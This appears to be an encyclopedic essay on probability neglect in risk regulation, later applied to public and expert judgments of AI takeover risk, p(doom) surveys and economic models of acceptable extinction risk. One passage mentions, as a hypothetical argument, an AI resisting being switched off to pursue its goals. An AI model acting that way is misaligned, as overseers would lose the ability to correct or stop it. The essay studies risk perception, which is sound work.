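A government that spends money to reassure frightened people could have used it to save lives elsewhere, and people who were never afraid help pay for it. Sunstein contrasts technocrats, who would ignore unfounded fear, with populists, who would act on public fear simply because the public feels it. He thinks both positions are too simple, and that experts should check the rules an alarmed public demands while officials try to calm unfounded fear with information. If information fails, he thinks officials may act to reduce the fear itself, provided the action is worth its cost.

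### Expert checks

Sunstein's main check is cost-benefit analysis. The method requires an agency to consider the odds, because the agency estimates a rule's benefits by multiplying the harm it would prevent by the probability of that harm. Economists usually defend the method as a way to avoid waste, but in *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Sunstein prefers to defend it as a way to correct predictable errors, such as those caused by intense emotion, cascades, and noticing a rule's benefits but not its costs.

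American courts have sometimes required agencies to consider probability. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration once argued that it could regulate a substance simply because it caused cancer, a position close to strict probability neglect. The Supreme Court told the agency to estimate the size of the risk. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down the Environmental Protection Agency's ban on asbestos products, citing the agency's own figures. Banning asbestos shingles would have cost $23 million to $34 million and saved an expected 0.32 lives, or $72 million to $106 million per life. Banning asbestos coatings would have cost $14 million to $54 million per life. Even with such estimates, officials must decide how much a life is worth. At $10 million, neither ban was worthwhile, but at $20 million the ban on coatings might have been.

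Sunstein also wants Congress to leave more decisions to specialists who are partly insulated from public alarm. He points to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that reviews the costs and benefits of proposed rules. It can prompt rules that the public hasn't asked for as well as discourage wasteful ones. President Obama appointed Sunstein to head it. But because the president chooses its head, the office is not very well insulated from politics, and its reviews depend on risk estimates that may be wrong. For example, EPA's estimate of the danger from arsenic later rose.

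### The appeal of visible action

Zeckhauser and Sunstein use the term *action bias* for the tendency to take excessive precautions against a frightening risk. They expect it to be strongest when officials can claim credit for acting or would be blamed for doing nothing.

Voters can only give credit for what they notice. Suppose a water agency can spend $10 million on guards at its reservoirs, which would prevent one expected death, or on new underground valves, which would prevent five. If voters would notice only the guards, an official who knows both figures still has a selfish reason to choose the guards.

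Zeckhauser and Sunstein cite the response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as an example of overreaction. A presidential commission expected the leak to cause less than one case of cancer, but Zeckhauser and Sunstein say that the public reaction stopped the construction of new nuclear plants in the United States for 30 years. They are confident that the coal and oil plants built instead did more harm to people's health. They also say that people misperceived the risk, and that *The China Syndrome*, a film about a narrowly avoided nuclear disaster released the same month, made such an accident easy to imagine. If people thought another accident was likely, the episode is a better example of misjudged probability than of neglected probability.

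Visible measures can still be worthwhile if they calm people. When information fails to do so, Zeckhauser and Sunstein recommend looking for something like a placebo, a cheap and highly visible measure that the public believes is effective, even if it hardly reduces the risk. But an official who only wants credit would choose the same kind of measure. A placebo may also conflict with honest information, because people may stop finding it reassuring once they learn that it does almost nothing. And some precautions make fear worse. Zeckhauser and Sunstein suggest that a police officer at the door of a college building may remind students of campus shootings.

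### Frightening people on purpose

Officials can also use probability neglect to make people take a risk more seriously. Sunstein notes that governments already use alarming images to discourage smoking, drug abuse and reckless driving, and he expects such images to work better than statistics.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein compare two campaigns against drunk driving. One tells drivers that each trip after drinking carries a 1 in 1 million chance of a fatal crash. The other shows a car wrapped around a tree and a grieving family. They predict the picture would be more effective, though they did not test this. The 1 in 1 million figure assumes that a driver does this 15 days a year. Over 40 years, that makes 600 trips and a total risk of about 1 in 1,700. Someone who considers each trip separately may dismiss the risk every time, so the picture could bring her behaviour closer to what the total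 risk justifies.

A picture of a catastrophe would be just as upsetting if the risk were 1 in 1 billion. Viewers can't tell from it how serious the danger is, so they have to trust that officials have checked.

Sunstein considers vivid warnings legitimate if the risk is serious and the government is democratically accountable, because citizens can then rebel against objectionable manipulation. He adds that companies use similar techniques to encourage people to take risks. His own example of state lotteries suggests that accountability is a weak safeguard. Elected governments have for decades run lottery advertisements that invite people to imagine great riches and ignore the odds, which he admits raises ethical issues. A better safeguard would be to print the odds beside a warning's vivid image, so that readers can check the danger. If Sunstein is right that frightened people pay little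 attention to probability, this would hardly weaken the warning.

A similar dispute arose over environmental impact statements, which federal agencies must write before approving major projects. Until 1986, agencies had to describe the worst case and say how probable it was. Environmental groups supported this rule, partly because a vivid worst case attracts public attention. The Reagan administration dropped it, and agencies can now leave out unlikely harms that are too remote or speculative. Sunstein thinks both sides acted rationally, given how the public was likely to react. He allows a focus on the worst case when a harm's probability is unknown. This exception matters for new technologies, because an agency that calls a harm too speculative to discuss may not know how likely it is.

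### Errors or values?

Sunstein's critics object that public fear may express values that experts have no special authority to overrule. In his review of Slovic's work, Sunstein quotes Joe Biden, then a senator, making this objection at Stephen Breyer's 1994 Supreme Court confirmation hearing. Breyer had written a book arguing that experts should have more influence over which risks the government tackles. Biden said that Americans know coal kills more people than nuclear reactors do but fear the reactors more. He called it presumptuous and elitist to assume that they would change their values if they saw a cost-benefit analysis.

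The psychologist Paul Slovic defends a similar view. He argues that ordinary people have a "rival rationality", because they consider more than the number of deaths when they judge risk. Suppose one hazard kills ten mountaineers a year who chose to climb, and another kills ten children a year who live beside a factory. Many people would want the government to act first on the factory, which the death counts alone would not justify. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic also attributes conflict over risk to distrust of the people who manage it, rather than to public ignorance or irrationality.

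Sunstein replies that some of Slovic's own findings weaken the case for a rival rationality. In Slovic's studies, people overestimated deaths from tornadoes, botulism and homicide and underestimated deaths from strokes, asthma and diabetes. They also thought that homicide killed more Americans than suicide, when the reverse was true. Someone may reasonably care more about preventing a murder than a suicide, but that doesn't justify believing that murder is more common. These findings show that people make factual errors, but not that these errors explain all their fears.

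Kahan, Slovic and colleagues make a broader objection in *Fear of Democracy* (2005). They describe Sunstein's ordinary person as an "irrational weigher", who tries to compare costs and benefits but gets them wrong. They propose that she is often a "cultural evaluator" instead, whose beliefs about danger reflect and reinforce her view of how society should be. This process is called *cultural cognition*. For example, a person who distrusts big business may see a nuclear plant as dangerous, while one who admires industry may see it as safe.

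In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, Kahan accepts that emotion strongly influences how people perceive risk, but denies that this makes their perceptions irrational. He draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who describes emotions as judgments of value. On this account, emotion helps people recognise what matters to them. Grief is the right response to the death of someone you value, as anger is to an insult if you value your honour. A regulator who felt nothing when a company endangered children without their parents' consent might be missing something important, even if she had counted the expected deaths correctly.

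The best evidence for cultural cognition is that members of the public often disagree with each other about risk. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Is cultural cognition an instance of “bounded rationality”?* points to disputes over climate change, gun control, nuclear power and the HPV vaccine. Probability neglect alone makes it hard to explain why the same nuclear accident terrifies some people and leaves others calm. But cultural values can't explain much of the laboratory evidence. Students gave less weight to the odds of side effects such as fever and insomnia than to the odds of losing money, even though these side effects have no obvious political meaning.

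Kahan and colleagues conclude that expert cost-benefit analysis not only corrects errors but also separates the law from ordinary people's ideas about a good society. An example that Sunstein gives for another purpose illustrates the disagreement. Juries tend to punish a company more severely if it did a careful cost-benefit analysis before selling a dangerous product. Sunstein suspects that jurors concentrate on the injury and forget how unlikely it was, but they may understand the odds and object to a company trading lives for money.

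In his reply, *Misfearing* (2006), Sunstein argues that cultural cognition is a product of *bounded rationality*, the limits on people's information, time and ability to reason. He says social influence is one cause of cultural differences. If a mother thinks a vaccine is dangerous because all her friends do, she may just be mistaken about the facts, even though the belief suits her worldview. He had already written in *Probability Neglect* that governments should respond to people's "reflective values, not to their blunders". Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answer that a real commitment to democracy rules out dismissing public perceptions as products of bounded rationality.

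Both sides could accept a test based on what people would want if they agreed about the facts. Suppose a resident opposes a nuclear plant because she thinks it will kill thousands of people. If she would drop her objection on learning that it will probably kill nobody, blocking the plant would not serve her values. But she might still object because she doesn't want a distant company to impose any risk on her town. That objection is about values, and a count of deaths doesn't measure it. Biden was in effect predicting that many Americans would still object after learning the facts.

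Cultural cognition makes this test hard to apply, because people may reject facts that threaten their values. It also creates a problem for the critics, because if the plant's supporters and opponents are both expressing values, telling the government to respect the public's values doesn't tell it whether to approve the plant. Kahan and colleagues acknowledge that the best defence of Sunstein's programme may be that a law based on expert analysis avoids declaring one group's way of life superior. Kahan had made the same concession on the law blog Balkinization (2005). He and his colleagues would prefer democratic procedures that are rational and respect different worldviews, but they say these would be difficult to design. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Risk regulation* (2006) judged their review better as a critique than as a plan for institutions.

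### A $100 million measure

Suppose a company has contaminated the drinking water of 5 million people, giving each of them a 1 in 1 million chance of a fatal cancer. Removing the contaminant would cost $100 million and prevent five expected deaths. One million of these people are frightened, and each would pay $80 to get rid of the fear, on top of what protection from the cancer is worth to them. Each death is valued at $10 million in the table unless otherwise noted.

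| What the analysis counts | Benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | $50 million | −$50 million |
| Deaths and fear, if the measure calms everyone | $130 million | +$30 million |
| Deaths and fear, if the measure calms half of those afraid | $90 million | −$10 million |
| Deaths only, valued at $25 million each because a company imposed the risk | $125 million | +$25 million |

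Counting fear reverses the answer, but only if the measure calms most of the people who are afraid. The answer also depends on whether a cheaper measure would calm them. An information campaign that cost $5 million and calmed 60% of them would produce a net benefit of $43 million, more than removing the contaminant would. If it calmed only 20%, the net benefit would be $11 million, and removing the contaminant would be better. The two options are equally good if the campaign calms about 44%.

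In 2002 Sunstein knew of no strategy that had been shown to calm people about an unlikely danger, and suggested that changing the subject might work best. In a later experiment by Silverman and colleagues, facts about terrorism sharply reduced fear, which makes information look more promising. Facts might not work as well for contaminated water, especially if people are angry with the company. In that case the last row of the table may describe their concern better than the rows that count fear. An analyst who used the higher value for each death and also added the full $80 million for fear might count the same objection twice.

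People who aren't afraid also have reason to object. If all 5 million people share the cost equally, each pays $20 for cancer protection worth $10. The 4 million who are calm lose a total of $40 million, while the frightened gain $70 million. Sunstein isn't troubled by this kind of redistribution unless it encourages people to neglect probability, which he thinks is unlikely.

A more serious problem arises if people's fear doesn't depend on the odds. At a risk of 1 in 1 billion, the cancer deaths prevented by removing the contaminant would be valued at only $50,000, but relief from fear would still be worth $80 million. A $60 million measure would then pass a cost-benefit analysis while protecting almost nobody from cancer. Counting fear in this way allows probability neglect to influence regulation, which cost-benefit analysis was supposed to prevent.

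Sunstein accepts part of this consequence, since he thinks reducing even baseless fear is a social good. He still favors a presumption against acting on unfounded fear, but a strong public movement for action can overcome it, because such a movement suggests that the fear is doing real harm. Campaigners and interest groups can create such a movement, however, so this exception may reward whoever is best at alarming people. Neither he nor Zeckhauser offers a way to put a monetary value on fear. Any such value should cover only the fear that would remain if the government did nothing. Sunstein points out that fear sometimes fades as people get used to a safe activity, and that regulating the activity can prolong the fear by making the activity seem dangerous.

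## Vivid takeover scenarios and judgments of AI risk

Sunstein accepts that officials may focus on the worst case when nobody knows how likely it is. An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over important decisions and people can't regain it, may be such a case. No takeover has happened, so nobody can estimate its probability from past cases. But films and novels have given many people a vivid picture of one, and some critics suspect that this picture explains much of the concern about AI.

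Their suspicion could be that vivid stories raise people's estimates of the risk, or that they make people insensitive to the probabilities they are given. Only insensitivity would be probability neglect, but nearly all the evidence about AI concerns people's estimates.

### How a story can raise an estimate

People often call the probability that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment *p(doom)*. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break it down into steps:

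p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that someone builds AI able to do all economically valuable work better than people, and p₂ is the chance that this AI then takes over. p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start. If its goals are good at first, p₄ is the chance that they later go wrong and nobody can correct them.

Someone who gives each step a 50% chance gets a p(doom) of 19%. If a novel makes every step easier to imagine and she raises each chance by 30 percentage points, to 80%, her p(doom) more than triples, to 61%. If she raised the chances only because the steps were easier to picture, this is an example of the availability heuristic, not probability neglect.

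A story can also contain an argument. For example, it might explain that an AI might resist being switched off because it can't achieve its goals once it is off. A reader who had never considered this has learned something relevant to p₂, so a higher estimate after a vivid story doesn't show that the imagery misled the reader.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured such a change at an event in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

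Attendees chose, before and after the event, one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 of them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate (midpoint of the range) | 50% | 70% |
| Mean estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
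| Agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The median overstates the change. If the person in the middle of the group moved from 59% to 61%, she would have crossed into the next range, and the median would have jumped by 20 points. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

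The event had no control group, and its audience had chosen to hear about a book with an alarming title. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just listened to for an hour, although their answers were anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and they may have been harder to persuade than those who answered both.

Even if the event did raise estimates, vividness may not have been the reason. The 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, while none of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them. Most of the 15 had presumably seen a film about dangerous machines but heard few of the arguments, so the arguments seem at least as likely as the images to explain the increase. To separate the two, Kestin and Soares would have needed another audience that heard the same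 arguments without the striking examples.

Before the event, 93% of participants wanted the risk to be a global priority, but only 57% put its probability at 40% or more. At least 36% therefore wanted priority for a risk they put below 40%. This doesn't establish probability neglect, since someone can reasonably call extinction a global priority at 10% as well as at 90%.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), as summarised in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), found that narratives about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, but no less concerned about its current harms. This is evidence that worrying about extinction doesn't reduce a person's other worries. It is only weak evidence about probability neglect, because participants could have become more concerned either by raising their estimate of the probability or by reacting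 more strongly to the same estimate.

### Two per cent or 1 in 30 million

A more basic problem with surveys of risk estimates is that the answers depend greatly on the question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 American college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of known probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for tails on a coin flip, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. They then estimated the chance of extinction by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, with the AI estimate down by a factor of 600,000.

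The follow-up added comparisons and switched to a "1 in X" format at the same time, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the fall. The format may matter on its own because people usually see percentages for fairly likely events, such as election results, and "1 in X" for rare ones, such as winning a lottery. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving one group the same comparisons as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and another group the "1 in X" format with only common risks, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five.

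Comparisons helped people tell chemical plants apart by giving meaning to the small probabilities the researchers supplied. In the extinction survey, people had to estimate the probability themselves, and a list of comparisons that ran down to 1 in 10 million may have suggested that extinction belonged near the rare end. The comparisons make an answer of 1 in 30 million easier to understand, since it is a hundredth of the risk of dying from lightning, but they don't make it more accurate.

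Other surveys have the same difficulty. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that the most common American estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, while the median was about 15%. Either figure could be reported as what the public thinks. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Forecasting Research Institute, says in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

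A test of probability neglect has to give people a probability, because estimates they make up on the spot may be poor measures of what they believe. If one respondent puts the risk at 2% and another at 20%, and both support the same law, the reason may be poor measurement rather than neglect.

### Whose probability?

There is no agreed probability of an AI catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner list published estimates of this probability, or p(doom), collected by the campaign group PauseAI. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky puts it above 95%. Among pioneers of the field, Geoffrey Hinton puts it at 50%, Yoshua Bengio at 20%, and Yann LeCun below 0.01%. The highest estimate is at least 9,500 times the lowest. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

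Someone who hears estimates this far apart, as the parents did with the two figures for Alar, has reason to respond very little to the low ones. If she averages Hinton's 50% with LeCun's 0.01%, she gets about 25%, and that average would barely change if LeCun lowered his figure to 1 in a billion.

Experts also seem unlikely to agree soon. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report a forecasting tournament that included specialists and "superforecasters", generalists known for accurate predictions. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI was 3%, compared with 0.38% for the superforecasters. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments during four months of discussion, but neither changed the other's views much, whereas some of the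 newcomers at Harvard had apparently changed theirs after one evening.

In the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a Forecasting Research Institute staff member expects that the question's wording affected these participants less than it affected the public, because most specialists already had views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. This is plausible but untested. If switching to "1 in X" lowered the specialists' 3% even a thousandfold, to about 1 in 33,000, it would greatly change the argument about AI.

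In public, AI pessimists mostly say that the odds of catastrophe are high. If fear made them neglect probability, we might expect them to say instead that the odds hardly matter. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk they found 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones, and the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

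This counts somewhat against probability neglect as an explanation of the experts' dispute. But as Koçak and colleagues point out, what people say in public may not match their private reasoning. A frightened expert might form her conclusion and then look for forecasts to support it.

Probability estimates also seem to alarm non-experts. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that his post drew over 110 million views, and that an online panic followed when millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. People who ignored probability would have had little reason to find these figures shocking. However, we can't tell from a news report whether 1% would have shocked them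 any less, and the Harvard survey took place six months before the panic, so it could not measure the reaction.

### Does the picture drive the concern?

Critics of the focus on extinction think frightening stories have distorted priorities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday as "fearmongering" and called for serious discussion of actual risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests this could happen when people describe AI systems as if they were human, which makes speculative minds and agents easy to picture. The review adds that the causal role of such descriptions still needs research.

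Some AI experts also think the popular picture is wrong. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One answered that the pressing danger was "evil corporations" using AI unethically, not evil AI. Another complained that people dismiss catastrophe as impossible.

A fear of AI can come from a film and still be justified, though the critics are probably right that films are a poor source of evidence about AI. People who had seen *The China Syndrome* had a vivid picture of a nuclear accident, but the safety of a given reactor depended on its valves and operators, not on the film. To show that concern about AI is excessive, critics need to argue that the risk is low or that precautions cost too much.

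Many of them make a different argument, that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs one version, in which such talk increases hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. It replies that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the talk of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's result is also evidence against distraction, but only within individuals. Governments and funders have limited budgets and could neglect present harms even if every voter cared about both present harms and extinction.

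Defenders of the concern reply that if the possible loss is extinction, precaution can be worthwhile over a wide range of probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues this from the general principles of risk management, and Growiec and Prettner try to quantify it.

### How much risk would be acceptable?

Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent planner choosing between two futures. In one, AI never takes over and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over and consumption grows by 30% a year, unless the AI turns out to be misaligned, in which case everyone dies immediately. The planner discounts the future by 3% a year. The largest risk of extinction she will accept depends mostly on her *risk aversion*, θ, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When θ is above 1, there is a limit to how much consumption can improve life, so even explosive growth adds little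 compared with what extinction would take away.

The extinction risk that the planner accepts depends heavily on the assumed value of θ. At θ = 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, she accepts the AI only if the risk is below 0.28%, but at θ = 1 she accepts a risk of up to 45%.

The assumed subsistence level matters almost as much. In the model, life at subsistence has a value of zero, and the published thresholds imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1. If subsistence cost $1,000 a year, that person would consume 47 times the minimum. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with that ratio.

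| Risk aversion (θ) | Largest acceptable risk, as published | Largest acceptable risk, if consumption is 47 times subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.2% |

The limit at θ = 1.5 rises from 0.28% to 9%, because people closer to subsistence have more to gain from growth. A planner who put the risk at 5% would then accept the AI, but one who put it at 15% would refuse. So people still have to argue about the probability of the loss, because its size alone doesn't settle whether to build such an AI. Growiec and Prettner advise caution, since economists have little experience applying this kind of utility function to extinction.

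The case for spending money on safety is more robust. Growiec and Prettner calculate that at θ = 1, the least favourable to precaution of the three assumptions, removing a 10% risk of immediate extinction would be worth 87.5% of all consumption every year. The other figures in the next table come from the same formula.

| Risk of immediate extinction | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
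| Share of yearly consumption worth paying to remove it | 2% | 19% | 87.5% | over 99.9% |

Although these sums assume that the money would remove the risk completely, which nobody knows how to do, they illustrate how a person who takes full account of probability would respond. Her payment rises about ninefold as the risk increases from 0.1% to 1%, but hardly rises between 10% and 50% because she has almost nothing left to give. Someone who supports equally drastic measures at 10% and 50% may therefore be taking full account of probability, while equal support at 0.1% and 1% would need another explanation.

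Growiec and Prettner overstate their case when they say that the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption even if LeCun's estimate were right. Their calculation assumes a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of later extinction if AI takes over. In their own illustration of LeCun's view, a takeover has only a 0.5% chance, which gives an overall risk of 0.01%. With 0.01% in the formula, removing the risk is worth about 0.2% of consumption. That is still far more than the roughly $50 million that, according to a source they cite, the world spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020.

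So the reply to the critics still holds, but only if the probability stays in the calculation. At a risk of 1 in a billion, the same planner would pay about 2 cents for every $1 million of consumption. Someone who says that any chance of extinction justifies any precaution is no longer making Growiec and Prettner's argument and is showing probability neglect in the strict sense.

### Risks that nobody pictures

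People may also give AI risk too little weight because they rarely think of it or can't clearly picture the danger. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), the risk communication expert Peter Sandman writes that people exaggerate a huge but unlikely risk if it arouses outrage, because they focus on its size, but dismiss it if it arouses little outrage, because they focus on its low probability.

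Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with public awareness of AI risk, asks 300 people recruited online to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. In a survey from before the alarm of September 2026, only 24% mentioned AI, robots or computers. Rethink Priorities (2024) likewise found that Americans worried much less about AI than about nuclear weapons or climate change. Decades of films about murderous machines evidently hadn't made AI the first catastrophe most people thought of.

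The Forecasting Research Institute describes a related problem in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about its tournament. People usually treat a very small probability as zero, but when asked to think about it, they treat it as much larger than it is. A respondent might therefore tell a pollster that AI has a 15% chance of killing everyone and then not think about it again for a year. Her answer would exaggerate her concern, but her behaviour would suggest she had none.

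Some routes to catastrophe are much harder to picture than others. In Growiec and Prettner's formula, p₄ covers an AI that serves people well for decades before something goes wrong. They also describe people slowly losing their sense of purpose and their influence over events in a world run by AI. One respondent in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* said the top misconception is that catastrophe would come from rogue AI, when it could come from slow, accumulating harms to society. If vividness determines how much people worry, they will worry too much about a sudden revolt relative to a slow decline, whatever the total risk.

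Vivid descriptions of the slow routes, with the odds printed beside them, might correct this imbalance.

### An experiment that would separate the two claims

Kestin and Soares collected estimates, as did the tournament's surveys, while Hoes and Gilardi measured concern. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) comes a little closer to testing for probability neglect, because it reports a survey of 120 AI experts and 400 American voters on the likelihood and impact of 18 AI risks and on their policy preferences. Researchers could use such data to see whether support for a policy follows likelihood or impact, as McGraw and colleagues did for terrorism. But the participants supplied the likelihoods themselves, and people who favour strict rules may say that a risk is likely in order to justify those rules.

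A direct test would vary both the vividness of the account and the probability. Half the participants would read a plain summary of an AI takeover that ends in human extinction, and the other half would read the same events as a detailed story with named characters. The researchers would tell each participant that a panel of forecasters with a good record puts the chance at 0.1%, 1%, 10% or 50%. Participants would then name the largest yearly tax they would support to prevent it.

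A control group would read about a hazard that is harder to picture but that a pilot group had judged equally bad, such as a chemical that slowly makes everyone infertile. The descriptions would use the same four probabilities.

The answers might follow any of several patterns. The amounts in this table are invented.

| Group | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain account | $5 | $20 | $80 | $200 |
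| Vivid account, if extinction now seems twice as bad | $10 | $40 | $160 | $400 |
| Vivid account, if readers doubt the panel's figures | $80 | $82 | $101 | $163 |
| Vivid account, if readers ignore the odds | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |

In the second row, the story doubles every amount but leaves people as sensitive to the odds as before. The last two rows are harder to tell apart. Suppose the story convinces readers that the true chance is about 20%, and they average that figure with the panel's. They will believe about 10% when the panel says 0.1%, and 35% when it says 50%. Their offers will then be nearly flat across the panel's low figures, because the story has raised their estimates there. They aren't neglecting probability, since they pay exactly what readers of the plain account would pay at the same beliefs.

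The researchers would therefore need to ask all readers afterward how likely they now think a takeover is. If offers follow these beliefs, the readers who offered $80 when told the risk was 0.1% doubted the panel's figure. If readers of the vivid story accept the 0.1% figure and still offer about as much as those told 10%, while readers of the plain account offer far less, the vivid story has produced probability neglect.

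The groups would need to be much larger than the 20 or so students who priced each version of the arsenic risk, probably a few hundred people each. The taxes would need to be affordable. Each participant should see one probability first and the other three afterwards. The first answers would show how people react to a single figure in the news, and the later ones whether the same people respond to the odds once they can compare them.
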